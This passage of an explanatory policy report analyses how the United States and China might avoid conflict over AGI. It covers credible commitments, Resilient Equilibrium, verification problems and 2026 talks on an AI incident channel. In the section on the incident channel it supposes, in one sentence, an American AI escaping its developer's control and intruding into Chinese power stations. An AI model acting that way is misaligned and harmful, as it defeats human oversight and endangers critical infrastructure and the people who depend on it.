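If Chinese leaders welcomed the prospect of an American AGI, they would have no reason to stop it. Mueller calls this an ambitious hope for now, but thinks reassurance and rewards could still make peace look somewhat better than war. American and Chinese companies could develop some technology together, or the two governments could be more open about their projects. Even a multinational project that left China out might reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would restrain it.

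Rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides keep their commitments, because a country that gets everything at once has no further reason to comply. If the reward is shared technology, it can improve the rival's ability to attack.

Lack of time is a bigger difficulty. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, and that a suspicious government can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms its suspicions. In 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought both countries would probably have new leaders by then. Leaders who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 have much less time to earn trust.

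Mazarr proposes a fuller program, Resilient Equilibrium, as an alternative to MAIM. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would write this promise into its military doctrine, be more open about its intentions, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate China. The two countries could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

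Meanwhile, the United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the program, however, is meant to build resilience. Mazarr wants to protect the AI industry by concealing, dispersing and defending its facilities, and to prepare the rest of society with much better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, public training and plans for keeping services going when systems fail. He also wants the country to always be able to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike.

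The promise not to attack does little by itself to solve the commitment problem. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. If China fears what the United States will do with superintelligence, a Chinese promise not to sabotage American projects does not reduce that fear, because it doesn't restrain the United States. Chinese leaders might break the promise as soon as they became frightened enough.

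The rest of the program is more promising because it reduces the need for trust. If neither country falls far behind and both can withstand an attack, neither has to depend on the other's goodwill. This approach works best if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge in many small, uneven steps, though he grants that a single profound threshold could change how both governments see the contest. The approach also requires the United States to be content with staying level or slightly ahead, but American export controls have aimed at the largest possible lead since 2022.

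### What would make a promise believable?

In their February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which the United States gets far ahead. They argue that restraint, a policy of not threatening rivals' survival, would mainly benefit the United States, since a preventive war would be terrible even for the winner. Such restraint has some precedent. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war.

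A promise is convincing only if a government that secretly wanted to dominate everyone would be unwilling to make it or unable to break it. Many generous gestures fail this test. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any American government, and that dominating its rivals is worth another 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. If the government prevents the war by spending an unrecoverable 30 on a goodwill gesture, a restrained government loses 10 overall, while an aggressive one gains 90. The gesture is therefore no evidence of restraint, and a clever rival might even take it as a sign of aggression.

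A better option is a deposit that the government forfeits only if it attacks. A restrained government loses almost nothing by posting it, but an aggressive government that expects to gain 100 from attacking would still give up a deposit of 30. The deposit has to be worth more than 100 to deter that government, and even that may be too little if AI makes domination more profitable.

| Commitment | Example | Why a rival might still doubt it |
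|---|---|---|
| Spend resources now that the government cannot recover | Large budgets for research on making AI obey its rules | An aggressive government would spend them too |
| Make a promise that would be embarrassing to break | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Embarrassment matters little to a country that dominates the world |
| Put valuable property at risk | AI chips in a country the United States does not control | The gains from domination might be greater, or the United States might take the chips back |
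| Give up the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | Rivals may be unable to check, and AI could invent other weapons |

Patell and Guest begin with measures the United States could take soon. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI should behave. The models would then be less likely to help attack another country. But developers cannot yet reliably make models follow these documents, and someone with access to a model can cheaply train the restriction out of it. A foreign government would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without the restriction.

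Congress could make it harder for a president to attack alone. American presidents have often used force without asking Congress first, including in the 2025 strikes on Iran. Reformers have proposed stronger requirements, but Patell and Guest show how an AI-enabled attack could fall outside them. A 2014 bill would have required consultation for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A cyberattack that disabled a country's defenses in an hour would be too short to qualify, and it might not involve any soldiers.

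Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. If the president gives no notice beforehand, the law requires a report only "in a timely fashion." Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline and informing more committees. This would help a little, but Chinese leaders would be unwise to rely on American legislators objecting in time when their country's survival is at stake. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm Chinese leaders, who might take them as a sign that the United States would soon have such weapons.

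More ambitious commitments might be more convincing but are much harder to accept. In one proposal, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recapture them during the attack, but it would have to succeed against two targets. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in self-defense, and a system that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets after a first strike by the United States. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such sacrifices today, and it is not obvious that it should.

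Restraint can prevent an attack even if it only partly reassures rivals. Suppose Chinese leaders are 95 percent sure that AI can bring dominance and, if so, 95 percent sure that the United States will get there. If they are also 98 percent sure that the United States would use that power against China, they see an 88 percent chance of disaster, just above the 87.5 percent that justified war in the simplified model. If restraint lowers the 98 percent to 90, the chance of disaster falls to 81 percent and they do not attack.

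Preventing sabotage is much harder, because in the model sabotage looked worthwhile at anything above 12.5 percent. To get below that, the United States would have to persuade Chinese leaders that the chance of the United States abusing its power was less than 14 percent. If each cyberattack carried a 1 percent risk of war, the figure would be about 41 percent, which would still be hard to achieve. Modest promises may therefore help prevent a war while doing almost nothing to stop covert attacks.

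Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that promises about military AI are hard to check. The same system can serve an army or a business, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell which might learn valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognizably different from commercial AI, for example by running on special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

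This could make ordinary military AI easier to monitor. It would do less to ease fears of AGI, because an unreleased civilian model might be able to design weapons without being labeled military.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these dangers. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they agreed, among other things, to improve communication about AI risks.

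The talks planned for September took place. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The discussion did not cover chip controls. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese side called the wider consultations candid and constructive.

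Five days later the White House announced that the summit had produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain.

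The channel could reduce a rival's fear that it is under attack. If an American AI escaped its developer's control and got into Chinese power stations, a quick warning might stop Chinese leaders from mistaking the intrusion for an American cyberattack. The channel does not address any fear China may have of what the United States would do after winning the race.

Bessent described broader plans in a speech on November 10. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Sharing test methods mostly reduces the danger from each country's own AI. It could also calm a rival if both governments learned to measure AI in the same way, because they would be less likely to misjudge who was ahead. But Trump had said in September that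 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Both governments had planned for the new dialogue to hold its own session in November, but it is unclear whether it did.

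If the military agreement is real, it reduces the fear of a flash war between automated systems. Neither government has said how the other could verify compliance. The agreement also leaves a president free to order an attack with AI-designed weapons. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which is unlikely to reassure anyone in Beijing who fears American dominance.

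According to the Chinese account, Trump also said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That may do more to prevent a crisis than anything the two leaders said about AI, since a crisis would most likely arise during a dispute over Taiwan. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Proposals to slow development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Such tools could reduce a rival's fear if they let each country confirm that the other had slowed down. A slower pace would also make a sudden leap by one side less likely and give each government more time to react. The letter does not reassure Beijing, because its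 signatories cannot speak for their companies or their government.

Dario Amodei's more detailed proposals, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

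Most of this would reduce the risk that American companies lose control of their AI, which endangers everyone, including Americans. The waiting period could also make it easier to bargain with rivals, because it would slow the shift in power. If each model needed three months to help build its successor, a 90-day wait would double the time between generations. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States was keeping to the rule. They would have no access to the evaluators' reports, and they might think that a government with the power to stop a company's training was taking control of AGI.

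On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact." It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Oversight and safety checks mainly address dangers within each country, but disclosure and independent checks could also reduce fear between rivals if foreign inspectors took part and looked at the most advanced projects, including secret ones.

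The United States is unlikely to accept that soon. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A compact that left out American companies would do little to reassure China. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for their two countries to coordinate on safety, so an agreement between them may be easier to reach than a global one.
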